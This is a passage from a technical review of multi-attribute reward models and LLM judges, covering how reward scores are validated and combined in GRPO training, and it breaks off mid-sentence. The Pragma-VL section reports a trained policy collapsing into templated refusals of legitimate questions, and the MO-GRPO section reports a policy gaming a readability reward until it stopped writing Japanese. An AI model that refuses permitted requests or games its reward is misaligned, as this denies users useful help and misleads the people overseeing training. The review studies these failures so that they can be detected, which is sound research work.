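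NVIDIA's later datasets moved back towards comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons to the existing ratings to test both kinds of training on the same data, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained single-score models and models that write a critique before scoring. HelpSteer's attributes remain in use. For example, *ORBIT* (2026) steers a model's responses on three of them (helpfulness, coherence and verbosity) without using the human ratings.

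### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

A sum with fixed weights gives safety the same weight in a question about algebra as in one about explosives. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) proposed ArmoRM, a reward model that sets the weights separately for each prompt.

A language model without its output layer processes the prompt $x$ followed by the response $y$. Its internal state at the last token is a vector, $f(x,y)$.

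**Scoring the attributes.** A linear layer $W$ turns this list into 19 scores, $\hat r = W^{\top} f(x,y)$. Training makes the predicted scores match the ratings $r$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| W^{\top} f(x,y) - r \big\|^2 .$$

The ratings come from eight datasets that use different scales, so the researchers rescaled them all to run from 0 to 1. No response has all 19 ratings, so the loss skips the missing ones. HelpSteer's correctness and another dataset's truthfulness remain separate heads because different raters applied different guidelines. The researchers froze the language model and trained only the linear layer, which can be done on an ordinary processor.

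**Correcting for verbosity.** Most of the scores rose with verbosity, so ArmoRM subtracts a share of the verbosity score from each:

$$r_i' = \hat r_i - \lambda_i\, \hat r_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

ArmoRM sets each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, $\lambda_i$ would be the covariance of the attribute and verbosity scores divided by the variance of the verbosity score. ArmoRM uses rank correlation instead, so it has to search for the value numerically.

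**Weighting the scores.** A small network called the gate reads only the prompt's internal state and returns weights $g_i(x)$, which are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y).$$

The gate learns from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry loss, while everything else stays frozen.

Here is one response scored with invented numbers and only three attributes. Its verbosity score is 0.60.

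| Attribute | Raw score | $\lambda_i$ | Corrected score | Weight on a cookery prompt | Weight on a prompt about mixing cleaning products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Correctness | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Final score** | | | | **0.626** | **0.744** |

If this is a response to the cookery prompt, its final score is 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.626. A response to the cleaning prompt with the same attribute scores gets 0.744.

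The aggregate can therefore change when no attribute score does. Suppose every response in training has the attribute scores in the table, and the share of cleaning prompts in a batch goes from 20% to 60%. The average reward rises from 0.650 to 0.697 even though the policy has not changed. Scoring every checkpoint on the same prompts removes this effect for single questions, but it may not for conversations, because ArmoRM treats earlier turns as part of the prompt. If the policy wrote those turns, a change in its first answer can change the weights applied to its second.

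Even on a fixed set of single questions, the aggregate can change while the average attribute scores stay flat. If safety rises by 0.1 on the half of the prompts where its weight is 0.6 and falls by 0.1 on the half where its weight is 0.1, average safety doesn't change but the aggregate rises by 0.025. A team that uses a gate should log both the scores and the weights for every prompt, and plot prompts with high safety weights separately.

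The verbosity correction removes the correlation with verbosity on the reference dataset, but training changes how the policy writes, so the correlation may come back in its new responses.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The single-score model that supplied its language model scored 83.6, and a HelpSteer2 reward model with more than 40 times as many parameters scored 89.3. But RewardBench checks only whether the better response gets the higher total, so a high score doesn't show that each head measures its own attribute.

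The model card, RLHFlow's *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, includes an example that shows why readers should be cautious about interpreting the model's attribute weights. For a prompt asking for synonyms for "beautiful", ArmoRM's predictions are fairly close to the human ratings, at 2.8 against 3 for helpfulness and 1.3 against 2 for verbosity. Yet the largest weight, 0.20, goes to code complexity, while instruction following gets 0.08. The gate that sets these weights learned whichever ones best predicted people's choices, and its training did not require them to make sense to a reader. LxzGordon, a developer on Hugging Face, later put a similar gate on HelpSteer2's five attributes alone, which do not include code complexity.

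### Learning from comparisons and ratings together

Comparisons are plentiful, while careful ratings of several attributes are scarce. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, therefore trained one network on both. Their model, SMORM, has a shared language model $f$ with two linear outputs. One output, $w_S$, gives a single preference score, and the other, $W_M$, gives the attribute scores. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

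$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(w_S^{\top}(f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\,\big\|W_M^{\top} f(x,y) - r\big\|^2 .$$

Unlike ArmoRM's published run, this joint training on comparisons and ratings changes the language model itself, so each kind of data can improve the internal state used to compute both outputs. The comparisons and ratings don't have to cover the same responses.

Zhang and colleagues offer two theoretical results. The first is a lower bound on the average attribute score $r_m$ in terms of the preference score $r_s$:

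$$r_m(x,y) \ \ge\ c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon .$$

The theorem is meant to show that a high preference score guarantees respectable attribute scores. It assumes that the internal states are bounded and varied enough, and that the attributes taken together tend to rise with preference. The guarantee covers only the average attribute score, so the safety score could be very low while the other attributes made up for it. And because the internal states are bounded, the inequality always holds for some sufficiently large $\varepsilon$. It is therefore informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small, which the theorem does not establish.

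With enough data, joint training also gives both outputs a lower expected error than training them separately, because two sets of labels carry more information about the shared network than one. This assumes that the same network settings are right for both tasks.

The researchers trained the reward models on Skywork80K, a collection of comparisons, and on HelpSteer2 ratings of responses in that collection, so any benefit came from the extra labels and not from extra text. They then tested the models on unfamiliar prompts from another collection, Unified-Feedback. They used the models' scores to train a policy with PPO and, separately, to pick the highest-scoring of up to 405 responses (best-of-n sampling). A larger reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback served as the proxy for true quality.

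With a two-billion-parameter model, a method that scores quality and length separately lost true quality under PPO, so controlling for length alone was not enough. Another strong method improved under PPO but got worse in best-of-n sampling as selection became stricter. Adding the scores of separately trained preference and attribute models helped under PPO but did worse in best-of-n sampling than the preference model alone, apparently because the attribute model was weak. SMORM did best in both tests, and did about equally well whether the reward came from its preference output alone or from both outputs. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the older methods showed no clear exploitation on unfamiliar data, but SMORM's lead was larger. The measure of true quality was another reward model, so these results measure agreement with a stronger proxy rather than with people.

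The attribute output's average score on RewardBench also rose, from 66.0 to 79.9 in one comparison and from 76.3 to 80.7 in another, although in the second its accuracy on the hard chat questions fell from 65.1 to 61.0. These figures come from averaging the attribute scores to pick the better response, so they cannot show whether an individual score, such as verbosity, became a better measure of its attribute.

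### What happened with a single score

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, trained a policy on three kinds of reward to compare their effects. The policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers questions about images. GPT-4o rated responses from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and harmlessness and weighted the two according to the question. It was instructed to give a bare refusal, such as "I cannot help with that", 0 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness. Such a refusal could therefore score higher than a harmful answer to a dangerous question, but it should have scored lower than a refusal that explained the risks, and lower than any useful answer to a harmless question.

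The single-head reward model predicts one overall score. The sequential model first trains heads for helpfulness and harmlessness, then freezes them and trains a small network to turn their outputs into an overall score. The parallel model learns all three scores at the same time. On pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least two points, the overall score was higher for the right response 79.1% of the time with the single-head model, 85.5% with the sequential model and 96.3% with the parallel model.

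The researchers then trained a policy on each reward with GRPO. The win rates below come from BeaverTails-V, a set of safety-related questions, where the original model scores 50% by definition. The last two columns come from SIUO, a test that pairs images and questions that are harmless separately but risky together. SIUO's measure of effective answers penalises simplistic refusals.

| Reward | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Successful attacks (lower is better) | SIUO: effective answers | SIUO: safe answers |
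|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 92.2% | 38.8% |
| Parallel | 62.7% | 67.9% | 31.7% | 95.2% | 63.5% |
| Sequential | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.5% | 95.8% | 39.2% |
| Single-head | 13.9% | 29.1% | 37.3% | 46.7% | 41.9% |

The policy trained on the single-head reward collapsed into giving templated refusals to harmful and legitimate questions alike. Attacks still succeeded less often than on the original model, and slightly more SIUO answers were safe, so a team tracking only those two safety measures would have thought the run was going well. The helpfulness win rate and the share of effective answers revealed the collapse.

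The comparison between the single-head and parallel designs is fairly well controlled, since both trained the whole system on the same data. The sequential design also froze most of its network before learning the overall score, so its weaker result may come from the freezing rather than the order of the steps. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, which could favour whichever reward model most closely reproduced its preferences.

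The parallel design makes diagnosis harder because the overall score that trains the policy has its own head. No formula ties that score to the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so it can rise while both stay flat. The same applies to SMORM when only its preference output supplies the reward. With HelpSteer2's weighted sum or ArmoRM, a reader with the logged scores and weights can recalculate the total and see exactly where a change came from. A separate overall head may give a better reward, as it did here, but the attribute curves can then only suggest why the reward changed.

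### Fixed attributes or criteria for each prompt

All these reward models apply the same attributes to every prompt, although what makes a response good varies with the task. Wang, Dong and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer* that earlier researchers judged summaries by accuracy, coverage and coherence, and long answers by relevance, factuality and completeness. Rubrics are even more specific, giving each prompt its own criteria.

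Fixed attributes are better than prompt-specific criteria for tracking changes during training. Every response gets a correctness score on the same scale, so a team can average over a thousand prompts and compare checkpoints. But a drop in the average from 3.2 to 2.9 doesn't show what went wrong in the responses. A failed criterion such as "says when to see a doctor" identifies the specific problem, but it gives only one yes or no per response, for one prompt. To plot a curve from such criteria, the team has to assign each one to an attribute and decide how to average the results.

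The choice of average can reverse the result. Suppose one prompt has nine correctness criteria and another has one.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with nine criteria | 9 of 9 pass | 6 of 9 pass |
| Prompt with one criterion | 0 of 1 pass | 1 of 1 passes |
| All ten criteria pooled | 90% | 70% |
| Average of the two prompts | 50% | 83% |

Pooling the criteria shows a regression in correctness, while averaging by prompt shows a large improvement. Neither method is a mistake, but pooling gives more influence to prompts with long rubrics, and averaging by prompt lets a single criterion on one prompt count as much as nine on another. The team needs to choose a method before the run starts and keep it, along with the assignment of criteria to attributes, fixed for every checkpoint.

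Gaps in the rubrics also matter. If a prompt's rubric has no safety criterion, the prompt adds nothing to the safety curve, even if the response is dangerous. A fixed safety head still scores that response, though the score may be inaccurate. A team that can run both fixed attributes and rubrics could use the fixed attributes to find out when a score fell and on which prompts, then check the rubric criteria for those prompts to see which requirements the responses stopped meeting.

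## Checking that each score measures what its name says

A judge or reward model returns a number for any attribute a developer names, even one it cannot detect. Before a team trusts a curve labelled "correctness", it should check that the scores respond to correctness and not to something that usually comes with it. The team should run these checks before training starts, on responses from the policy it is about to train, because a faulty score is hard to tell apart from a real change in the policy once training is under way.

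### Agreement with human ratings

The most direct check is to have people rate the attribute on a sample of responses and compare their ratings with the scores. The level of agreement then needs to be compared with a baseline. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three inexpensive judges on a sample of HelpSteer2 in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. The judges matched the human rating exactly 39%, 47% and 55% of the time, while a baseline of constant ratings matched it 60% of the time. Constant ratings can match this often when the human ratings cluster on one level.

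Two judges may agree because they share the same errors, so agreement between judges is no substitute for agreement with people. On HelpSteer2, agreement among these three judges and a classifier called Jev averaged 0.66, but their agreement with the human labels averaged only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Length and formatting alone can also predict many labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that predictors given only surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. RewardBench's designers tried to control for length by making the better response at most as long as the worse one, so picking the shorter response is correct on 59.7% of pairs. A head that beats chance on such data may have learned only these surface cues.

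A team can also check each head by comparing its scores with the human ratings of the other attributes. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that human helpfulness ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with verbosity and 0.08 with response length. If a helpfulness head has a correlation of 0.4 with length on the same responses, it is probably rewarding something the annotators did not. The same data can't show whether a correctness head measures correctness or helpfulness, because the two human ratings almost coincide. To find out, the team needs responses on which the two ratings differ, such as a correct answer in a format the user can't use.

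A judge's correlation with human scores does not measure how harsh or lenient the judge is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited twelve judges on student essays, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. On 977 Portuguese essays, every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the judges' average scores spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A constant offset cancels out when the same judge scores every checkpoint, but not if the judge changes during the run. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by 133 points, which would look like a severe regression on a training curve. Scoring 20 fixed essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

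The team has to repeat these checks for each attribute, since a judge can be reliable on one and not on another. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports reliability of 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity on HelpSteer2, but 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. The usual minimum is 0.7. Missing verdicts can also affect one attribute more than others. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes one setting in which the study's program failed to extract GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety verdict 33% of the time, against 0.12% for correctness. The program recorded each failure as "no preference", so many such failures would make a safety curve look misleadingly flat.

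### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Human ratings show whether a score tracks an attribute in a particular sample. To find out whether the score responds to the attribute itself, the team can edit a response and score both versions. The team needs some edits that should change the score and some that shouldn't, because a judge that gives every response a 3 would pass every test where the score should stay the same.

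Chen and colleagues ran both tests on seven judges that assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, or removed a hedge such as "may". Others changed only the format, tone or word order. Three people independently decided whether each edit had changed how much the sentence claimed. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not have affected it, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have. They changed it on only 21% of the edits that removed a hedge.

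A correctness curve from such a judge could stay flat while the policy became overconfident. But the figures cover one kind of judgement on scientific claims and count only score changes large enough to cross a threshold. GRPO training can respond to small differences, so for a reward the team should record the size of each change.

It is hard to edit one attribute of a text without changing others. Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences with filler, and it added phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. In a first batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought that 67% had changed in meaning. A program that blocked such phrases cut this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether extra detail changes a claim, and the researchers dropped both of their length edits. People should therefore check a sample of the edited pairs before using them to test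 a head.

Rewriting with a language model has a similar problem, because the model may correct typos or tidy the formatting while it changes the attribute. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. For a response $y$ that has the attribute, the model first writes a version without it, $y_0$, and then rewrites $y_0$ to restore it, giving $y_1$. The estimated effect is

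$$R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0).$$

Both versions have been through the rewriter, so its side effects should cancel. In one example, the attribute was whether a film review started with a vowel, which should not affect the score. A review that started with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

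The method assumes that side effects are the same in both directions and add to the reward independently of the attribute. On several leading reward models, it found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses did. A correlation with length in the training log is therefore a reason to run an edit test, but it doesn't prove that length itself raises the score.

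Reber and colleagues tested overall rewards, but a team can score the same pairs with each attribute's reward head and compare the changes in score with a table of expected changes.

| Edit | Correctness | Safety | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a true figure with a false one | Falls | No change | No change |
| Replace a safety warning with neutral text of equal length | May fall | Falls | No change |
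| Add a paragraph that repeats the answer | No change | No change | Rises |
| Reword without changing the meaning | No change | No change | No change |

Unexpected changes show where one attribute affects another's score. The correctness score may fall when the warning is missing, because HelpSteer counts a missing fact against correctness. The warning counts toward both attributes by definition, so this overlap is not an error in the head.

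Even the test in the last row is hard to pass. *reWordBench* (2025) found that small changes that preserved meaning, or at least the ranking of the two responses, lowered the accuracy of leading reward models, sometimes to well below chance. Its 28 kinds of change include paraphrasing and converting text to speech and back. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes that changes like these may not preserve meaning perfectly, so some of the lost accuracy may be legitimate. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested ArmoRM's overall score with ten kinds of change and found statistically significant effects for two.

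Inspecting the network does not replace these tests. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, can split a score into contributions from the network's components. On two production reward models, those contributions did not predict which components mattered when the researchers intervened on them.

### Two curves with one piece of information

Heads on the same reward model are especially likely to share an error. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, each head multiplies the same internal state $f$ by its own weights, $r_k = w_k^{\top} f$. If training changes the average internal state by $\Delta f$, the average score from head $k$ changes by

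$$\Delta r_k = w_k^{\top} \Delta f .$$

If the policy changes only by writing longer responses, $\Delta f$ reflects length, and the score from every head that gives positive weight to length will rise. In the following invented run, each extra 100 tokens adds 0.10 to the helpfulness score and 0.08 to the correctness score, while the real quality of the responses stays the same.

| Average length in tokens | Helpfulness score | Correctness score |
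|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 320 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The two attributes improve together in the plot because, apart from rounding, the correctness score is always 0.2 plus 0.8 times the helpfulness score. The correctness curve therefore adds no information, though a reader may take each curve as support for the other. With equal weights, the aggregate of the two scores rises from 0.55 to 0.73, and all of that gain is due to length.

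The team can learn more by comparing responses to the same prompt from a single checkpoint, which GRPO produces anyway, than by correlating the two curves. Any two scores that rise steadily during a run will be highly correlated, so a high correlation would not expose the problem. If the longer responses in each group score higher on both heads, and the heads agree much less among responses of similar length, length is probably the link. Longer responses may actually be better, so the team should then add a paragraph of repetition to some of them and check whether both scores rise.

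A judge's instructions can create the same link. Feuer and colleagues told judges, in a prompt adapted from earlier work, that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. If a judge follows both hints, brevity will raise both scores.

### How many attributes a reward model can tell apart

A head can only measure an attribute that its network represents. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, MRMBench, to test whether reward models represent harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze the reward model and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict human labels from the model's internal state. The benchmark's easy version has two labels per attribute, such as harmful and harmless, and its hard version has three.

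GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the best average on the easy version, 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the hard version, they scored 67.0% and 62.0%. A model that did well on one attribute could do poorly on others. On the hard version, RM-Mistral-7B scored 79.3% for harmlessness but only 28.2% for correctness and 21.4% for coherence, both worse than random guessing among three labels.

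The easy version may also overstate what some models represent. Five reward models all scored exactly 90.9% for complexity, as they would if each probe always predicted the most common label. If so, 90.9% is just the share of examples with that label and isn't evidence that the models represent complexity.

MRMBench results correlated strongly with the quality of policies trained with PPO on the same reward models, so the benchmark can help a team choose a model to build on. But a probe learns from new labels, so its success shows only that the network contains information a head could use. If a safety probe does well and the model's own safety head does badly, retraining the head may be enough. If both do badly, the network probably needs better training data.

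### Halo

A judge's overall impression of a response may influence every rating it gives. Researchers who study human raters call this the halo effect. If an elegant answer gets a high safety score because it is elegant, the safety curve will rise when the policy's style improves.

High correlations between ratings do not prove halo, because good responses are often good in several ways. Even a perfect judge would tend to rate a strong model above a weak one on both accuracy and clarity. Showing halo requires evidence that a judge's ratings correlate more than the quality of the responses can explain.

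Sunkavalli's audit addresses this by subtracting an estimate of quality first. The twelve judges rated each Portuguese essay on five writing skills, from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. A statistical model, the many-facet Rasch model, then predicts each rating from the quality of the essay $\theta_n$, the severity of the judge $\alpha_j$ and the difficulty of the skill $\delta_d$:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{level } k)}{P(\text{level } k-1)} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k .$$

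Here $\rho_r$ allows for differences between repeated runs, and $\tau_k$ sets how hard it is to reach level $k$. The residual is the actual rating minus the predicted one, on a standardised scale. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals for different skills.

Suppose the model predicts 120, 160 and 80 for three skills, and the judge gives 160, 200 and 120, so all three residuals are +40. If all three are −40 on the next essay, the judge seems to apply its own impression of each essay to every skill. Residuals of +40, −40 and 0 within one essay would suggest that it judges each skill separately.

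Before this adjustment, the average correlation between a judge's ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges. The correlation that remained afterward, called residual halo, averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Much of the raw correlation therefore came from differences between essays. Part of the residual halo may also reflect a real relationship between skills, because the model allows each essay only one level of quality and two skills may be related in ways that this single level doesn't capture.

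It is still unclear whether judges show more halo than people. In the planned analysis, the judges appeared somewhat worse than trained raters of English essays, whose residual halo was 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on another. Sunkavalli then had judges rate the same English essays on the same traits and fitted one model to the judges' and humans' ratings. This time the judges' median was lower than either human rater's score on both sets, at 0.19 compared with 0.36 and 0.47 on the first, and 0.37 compared with 0.53 and 0.59 on the second.

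The comparison reversed, and the human figures rose even though the human ratings had not changed. A likely reason is that the joint model estimates each essay's quality mostly from the many judges, so it treated the human raters' departures from the judges' consensus as residuals. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved and warns against comparing residual halo between studies that use different rating scales or fit the model differently.

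These data all come from essays, and writing skills may overlap more than safety and verbosity do, so a team can't assume the figures apply to its own reward. It can still use the method if people have rated the same responses on each attribute. The team puts the scores and the human ratings on the same scale, subtracts the ratings from the scores, and checks whether the errors for different attributes are correlated. If they are, the scores share something that the human ratings do not, which could be halo or a common preference for length. Halo in the human ratings can also cause this correlation, so it is better to have different people rate each attribute.

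### When separate scores collapse into one

In an extreme case, scores for different attributes become almost interchangeable. Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to compare responses to 500 difficult prompts from the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. They call this factor collapse, because a single factor could account for nearly all the variation in the scores. If all five scores had ordinary correlations of 0.93 with one another, one factor would explain (1 + 4 × 0.93)/5, or about 94%, of their variance.

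The judges in this comparison scored models ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model, to GPT-4. OPT-125M is probably worse than GPT-4 on almost every criterion, so part of the correlation probably reflects real differences between the models. Neighbouring checkpoints of one policy differ much less, and a team should measure the correlations on those instead. If the correlations are still near 0.93, five curves give little more information than one.

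Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the five scores explained each judge's overall verdict. Even a formula that allowed for interactions between criteria left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. A team that trains on a judge's overall verdict therefore can't assume that the criterion scores account for the reward. Calculating the overall score from the criterion scores avoids this problem but doesn't prevent the collapse.

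### Judging one criterion at a time

When a judge rates every criterion in one call, its impression from one rating can influence the next, an effect called halo. Sunkavalli tested separate calls on 125 essays with six of the cheaper judges. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This is direct evidence that separate calls can reduce halo, but it is less secure than the pre-registered results because Sunkavalli added the test after the planned study.

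Scoring each criterion in a separate call seems to matter less for accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three judges on nine human-labelled datasets, with 5,003 judgements per judge, and reached the same main conclusions whether the judges read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. Of the 27 accuracy comparisons with Jev in each mode, eight showed a significant difference with one criterion at a time and seven with the whole rubric. In both modes, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven datasets with graded ratings. The whole-rubric runs came eight days later, so an unannounced model update could have hidden or created a small difference between the two modes.

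The two results are compatible because a judge can make the same number of errors in both modes, but in one mode its errors may occur together on several criteria of the same response. Average accuracy would not change, but the attribute curves would become less independent.

For the three judges, scoring the whole rubric at once cost 55%, 56% and 82% as much as scoring each criterion in a separate call, although a change in how requests were routed may explain the 82% figure. Separate calls therefore cost less than twice as much here, even though there are many more of them. Feuer and colleagues found that switching between the two modes changed absolute scores dramatically but largely preserved the ranking of models, so a team should not switch modes partway through a curve. If separate calls are too expensive for every training response, the team can use the whole rubric for the reward,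 score a fixed sample from each checkpoint one criterion at a time, and plot the two sets of scores as separate curves.

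## Combining the scores without losing sight of the parts

GRPO needs one reward per response, so a team with several accurate scores still has to combine them, usually in a weighted sum. The weights alone don't determine how much each score influences training. A sum also lets gains on one score offset losses on another.

### Stated weights and effective weights

When the reward is a weighted sum, the advantage that GRPO gives response $j$ within its group is

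$$A_j = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,j} - \bar r_k),$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the group's average score on component $k$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. The average level of each component cancels out. What counts is how much its scores differ among responses to the same prompt. If two components have equal weights, and their scores vary by 0.2 and 0.02 within a group, the first moves the update about ten times as much as the second.

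The effective weight of a component is therefore its stated weight times its standard deviation within groups, $w_k\sigma_k$. Here are the four stated weights from the assistant in the first section, with invented standard deviations.

| Attribute | Stated weight | Standard deviation within groups | Product | Share of effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 53% |
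| Safety | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 8% |
| Correctness | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 13% |
| Concision | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 26% |

Concision has more than three times the influence of safety, even though the team gave safety three times the weight. Anyone who logs component scores for every response can calculate each component's share of the influence, average it over many groups and plot it beside the score curves. These shares change during a run. Once nearly every response passes the safety check, the spread in safety scores is close to zero and training does almost nothing to keep safety high. If failures return, safety regains influence, but only in groups that contain both safe and unsafe responses.

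Correlations between components matter too. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how closely each reward tracks the advantage in a very large group. For an unweighted sum, the correlation is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{l \neq k} \mathrm{Cov}(r_k, r_l)}{\sigma\,\sigma_k}.$$

If two rewards with spreads of 0.2 and 0.02 have the same positive weight and are uncorrelated, their correlations with the advantage are 0.995 and 0.10. If their correlation with each other is −0.5 instead, the reward with the smaller spread has a correlation of −0.42 with the advantage. Training then tends to favour responses that score worse on that reward, despite its positive weight.

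Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The reward with the wider spread dominated training, and in the run whose spreads they plotted, that was readability. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The policy avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese. The readability measure was clearly also at fault, since it gave one English sentence a score of 0.99. But when the researchers kept this measure and gave both rewards equal influence, readability rose only to 0.69 and accuracy rose to 0.66. GPT-4o-mini preferred these translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's.

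### Normalising each score separately

To equalise the influence of the rewards, Ichihara and colleagues divided each reward's differences by its own standard deviation before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same step and then rescale the results across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Before that rescaling, the advantage is

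$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,j} - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The GDPO paper's main argument for its method is that GRPO discards information. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the better response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. GRPO therefore gives no more credit for earning both rewards than for earning one. GDPO gives −0.71 and +0.71 in the first case, where the responses tie on one reward, but −1.41 and +1.41 in the second.

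*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) extends the argument to continuous scores for image captions. Under GRPO, two captions with the same total score get the same advantage when compared with the same alternatives, whatever their balance of precision, coverage and language quality. Normalising each score separately can distinguish them, but it still produces one number per response, and some trade-offs still cancel. In the two-response example, if one response earns only the first reward and the other earns only the second, both methods give both responses an advantage of zero.

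Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model chooses a software tool and fills in its parameters. One reward checked the format and the other scored the correctness of the call. In median curves over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, both rewards ended higher with GDPO than with GRPO. On a separate benchmark, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy with 80.7% of responses in the correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO.

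They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so that a response leading by two rewards gets a larger advantage than one leading by one. Accuracy was 29.3%, but none of the responses had the correct format. The reward scales may explain the format failure, since correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1. Without the division, a difference in format alone produced a small update.

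Separate normalisation enlarges small differences whether or not they mean anything. If safety scores within a group differ by 0.02 only because the judge is inconsistent, GDPO gives that noise as much influence as real differences in helpfulness. Rare events can also have a large influence. In a group of 16 responses with one unsafe answer, that answer gets a safety advantage of −3.75, whereas in an evenly split group each unsafe answer gets about −1. A team may want a strong reaction to a rare safety failure, but probably not to a rare mistake by the judge. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly describes this kind of normalisation as fragile when scores are binary, tied, skewed or prone to outliers.

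GDPO also did badly in another group's experiment. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. GDPO kept 97.8% of responses within the limit, but average accuracy fell from 25.8% before training to 13.4%. Training on a plain weighted sum reached 39.0%. Separate normalisation without GDPO's rescaling across the batch reached 38.8%, so the normalisation alone does not explain the collapse. Liu and colleagues had found that leaving out the rescaling occasionally stopped training from converging. On tool calling, however, GDPO was more accurate than the plain sum for both models tested.

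Their own method, DVAO, reached 42.2% accuracy with 99.9% of responses within the limit. It multiplies each separately normalised score by its share of the effective weight, as in the last column of the table above. The standard deviations then cancel, leaving

$$A_j^{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k (r_{k,j} - \bar r_k)}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}.$$

DVAO's numerator is the same as in GRPO with a weighted sum, so the components have the same relative influence within a group. Only the denominator differs, which makes updates smaller in groups where the components conflict. DVAO would therefore not give a low-variance safety score more influence.

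ENCORE, a method from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, makes the opposite assumption about scores that vary widely. It gives less weight to rules whose ratings have high entropy, meaning that they spread evenly over the scale:

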